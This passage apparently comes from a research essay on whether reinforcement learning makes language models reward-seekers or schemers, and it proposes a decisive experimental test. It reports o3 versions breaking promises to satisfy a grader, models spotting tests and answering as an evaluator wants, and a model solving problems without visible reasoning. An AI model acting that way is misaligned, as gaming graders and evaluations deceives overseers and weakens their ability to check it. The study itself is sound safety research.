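The experiments so far used examples that people had prepared before training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, rewards some of the network's own responses. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, it can't distinguish networks that seek reward from aligned ones.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two with an intervention in Woodward's sense. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other swapped these preferences. Then they put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise. A difference in how the copies behave shows how far the model's behaviour depends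 on what it has learned about the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Share of cases in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

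A general improvement in using information from the documents is unlikely to explain the later version's behavior. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between users' and developers' preferences, with no grader involved. On coding tasks, the models' sensitivity to these preferences changed comparatively little during training, while their tendency to side with the grader rose.

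The simplicity prior might favour reward-seeking because it is a short goal, but the prior alone can't explain the increase, since "do what the grader rewards" didn't get shorter during training. The later training data would also have to rule out competing goals, for instance through tasks where the grader rewarded something the designers hadn't intended. Alternatively, the network may have learned more about how grading works and so become able to pursue reward more effectively.

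Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't distinguish a network that seeks reward for its own sake from a schemer that seeks reward to protect some other goal, because both would follow the grader. The result may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so we don't know which factor is responsible for the different results.

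### Selection and the starting odds

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that making training more varied, without using more computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

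The basic mathematics of selection shows how this could happen. Suppose a share p of a network's responses have some trait, and that they earn Δr more reward on average than the others. If each training step changes the probability of a response in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average, then the share changes by

Δp = η p(1 − p) Δr

where η sets the size of the step. The right-hand side is η times the covariance between having the trait and earning reward. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe changes in gene frequency. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies that equation to language models in order to track traits that the reward doesn't explicitly target. Real networks are messier, because strengthening one response also changes the probability of others that share its weights.

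Three things follow for the argument about scheming:

- If schemers and aligned networks earn exactly the same reward, Δr is zero and selection leaves their relative frequency alone. Whatever determined the starting frequency then determines the result, apart from chance.
- A trait can spread because it accompanies something useful. If long-term planning earned reward and scheming often came with it, scheming could increase without earning anything itself.
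- When p is small, growth is slow. Of two traits with the same advantage, the one that is already common gains more at each step. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to study how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome.

Now suppose a network can earn reward through a habit that works in only one environment or through a general strategy that works in all of them. At the start, the habit is one-hundredth as common as ordinary behaviour and the general strategy one-millionth. Each step in which either one helps multiplies its odds against ordinary behaviour by 1.01. The network trains for 2,000 steps, divided equally among the environments. (These numbers are invented.)

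| Environments | Steps that favour each habit | Final odds of the habit | Final odds of the general strategy | Share of responses using the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4.4 million | 439 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 210 | 439 | 68% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.07 | 439 | 99.8% |

Every training step strengthens the general strategy, but each habit is strengthened only by steps in its own environment, so variety can favour the general strategy even if it starts out 10,000 times rarer. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reasoning about reward dominate, however low its initial probability.

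Simplicity can affect the outcome here by setting the starting odds. If we convert the initial frequencies into bits, the habit takes 6.6 bits and the general strategy 19.9. Under a simplicity prior, we would also expect variety to help the general strategy, because a network that relies on habits has to store one for each environment. Two habits take 13.3 bits, which is still less than the general strategy, but ten take 66.

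The two models differ in whether the length of training matters. Under the simplicity prior, the general strategy is ahead of the habits whenever there are more than three environments, however long training lasts. In the selection model with two environments, the habits are ahead by about 70 to 1 after 1,000 steps, but the general strategy is ahead by 2 to 1 after 2,000. An experiment that varied both the number of environments and the length of training could distinguish the two models.

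Selection also can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. If a strategy begins with a probability of 2^(−50) per response, a billion responses would have about a one in a million chance of including it. Under the simplicity prior, such a strategy can win if its rivals are even rarer. In reinforcement learning, it would first have to appear, perhaps because earlier training had made it more likely.

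### Designing a decisive test

All these experiments changed something and observed the result, but nobody had first measured how many bits the competing rules would cost and then predicted which one the network would learn. With both steps added, the fine-tuning test suggested earlier could go like this:

1. Take a pretrained model and choose two rules that give the same answers on a set of training examples but different answers elsewhere.
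2. Teach each rule to separate copies of the model, using extra examples that distinguish the two. Confirm that both kinds of copy reach the same loss on the shared examples.
3. Measure the cost of each rule, for instance by the information that a copy absorbs while learning it, as described earlier.
4. Publish a prediction of which rule will win and how often, before anyone trains a model on the shared examples alone.
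5. Train at least 100 fresh copies on the shared examples, with different random seeds, and test them where the rules disagree.
6. Repeat the experiment with other pairs of rules, so that the difference in cost varies.

Rules with small differences in description length are the best choice. The table compares the idealized model with a weaker bias, in which a four-bit difference doubles the odds.

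| Difference in cost | Cheaper rule wins, if one bit doubles the odds | Cheaper rule wins, if four bits double the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 67% | 54% |
| 2 bits | 80% | 59% |
| 4 bits | 94% | 67% |
| 50 bits | Practically 100% | 99.98% |

With 100 runs, chance would typically move these percentages by five points or less, so a difference of two or four bits would be enough to distinguish the two hypotheses. A difference of 50 bits would be useless, because every run would probably end the same way under both. Measuring such small differences accurately would be difficult. Averaging over many copies would help, and so would looking at the trend across pairs instead of any single pair.

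It would be worth using a second measure of cost that doesn't involve description length. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, discuss the local learning coefficient, written λ, which is lower for solutions that sit in broader regions of low loss. For Bayesian learning from n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds of solution U against solution V is

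n (loss of V − loss of U) + (λ of V − λ of U) log n

If the losses are equal, only the second term remains, so doubling the number of examples multiplies the odds by 2 to the power of the difference in λ. Under the simplicity prior, adding examples that both rules fit would not change the odds. Varying the number of these examples would therefore show whether λ or the simplicity prior predicts better.

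The same formula shows why step 2 has to be strict about loss. Suppose solution U has a λ lower by 5 than solution V, but a loss higher by 0.001 per example. With 1,000 examples, the simpler U is favoured by a factor of about e^34, but with 100,000, the more accurate V is favoured by about e^42. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the case in which U is a simple, misaligned solution and V is the intended one. In an experiment, the effect of a loss difference too small to notice could be mistaken for a preference about simplicity. Their formula describes Bayesian learning, so gradient descent might not follow it.

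The other half of Woodward's criterion requires varying factors that the simplicity prior leaves out. The experimenters should repeat the runs, changing the optimizer, the order of examples and the step size in turn. They should also include pairs in which the simpler rule covers situations further from the training data, because there the simplicity prior and the similarity explanation of Li and colleagues make opposite predictions. If changing the optimizer changed which rule the network learned, while the measured simplicity of the rules stayed the same, the prior would be missing a factor that makes a difference, even if it had predicted the first set of runs well.

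For goals, a suitable pair would be "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards". Experimenters could train copies of a model on tasks where the two goals coincide, then use the contrasting documents of Højmark and colleagues to find out which goal each copy follows. Asking the model, or telling it in the prompt what the grader prefers, would be less reliable, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized such questions as tests and chose the answer they thought an evaluator wanted. Reading the model's written reasoning may also become less useful, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
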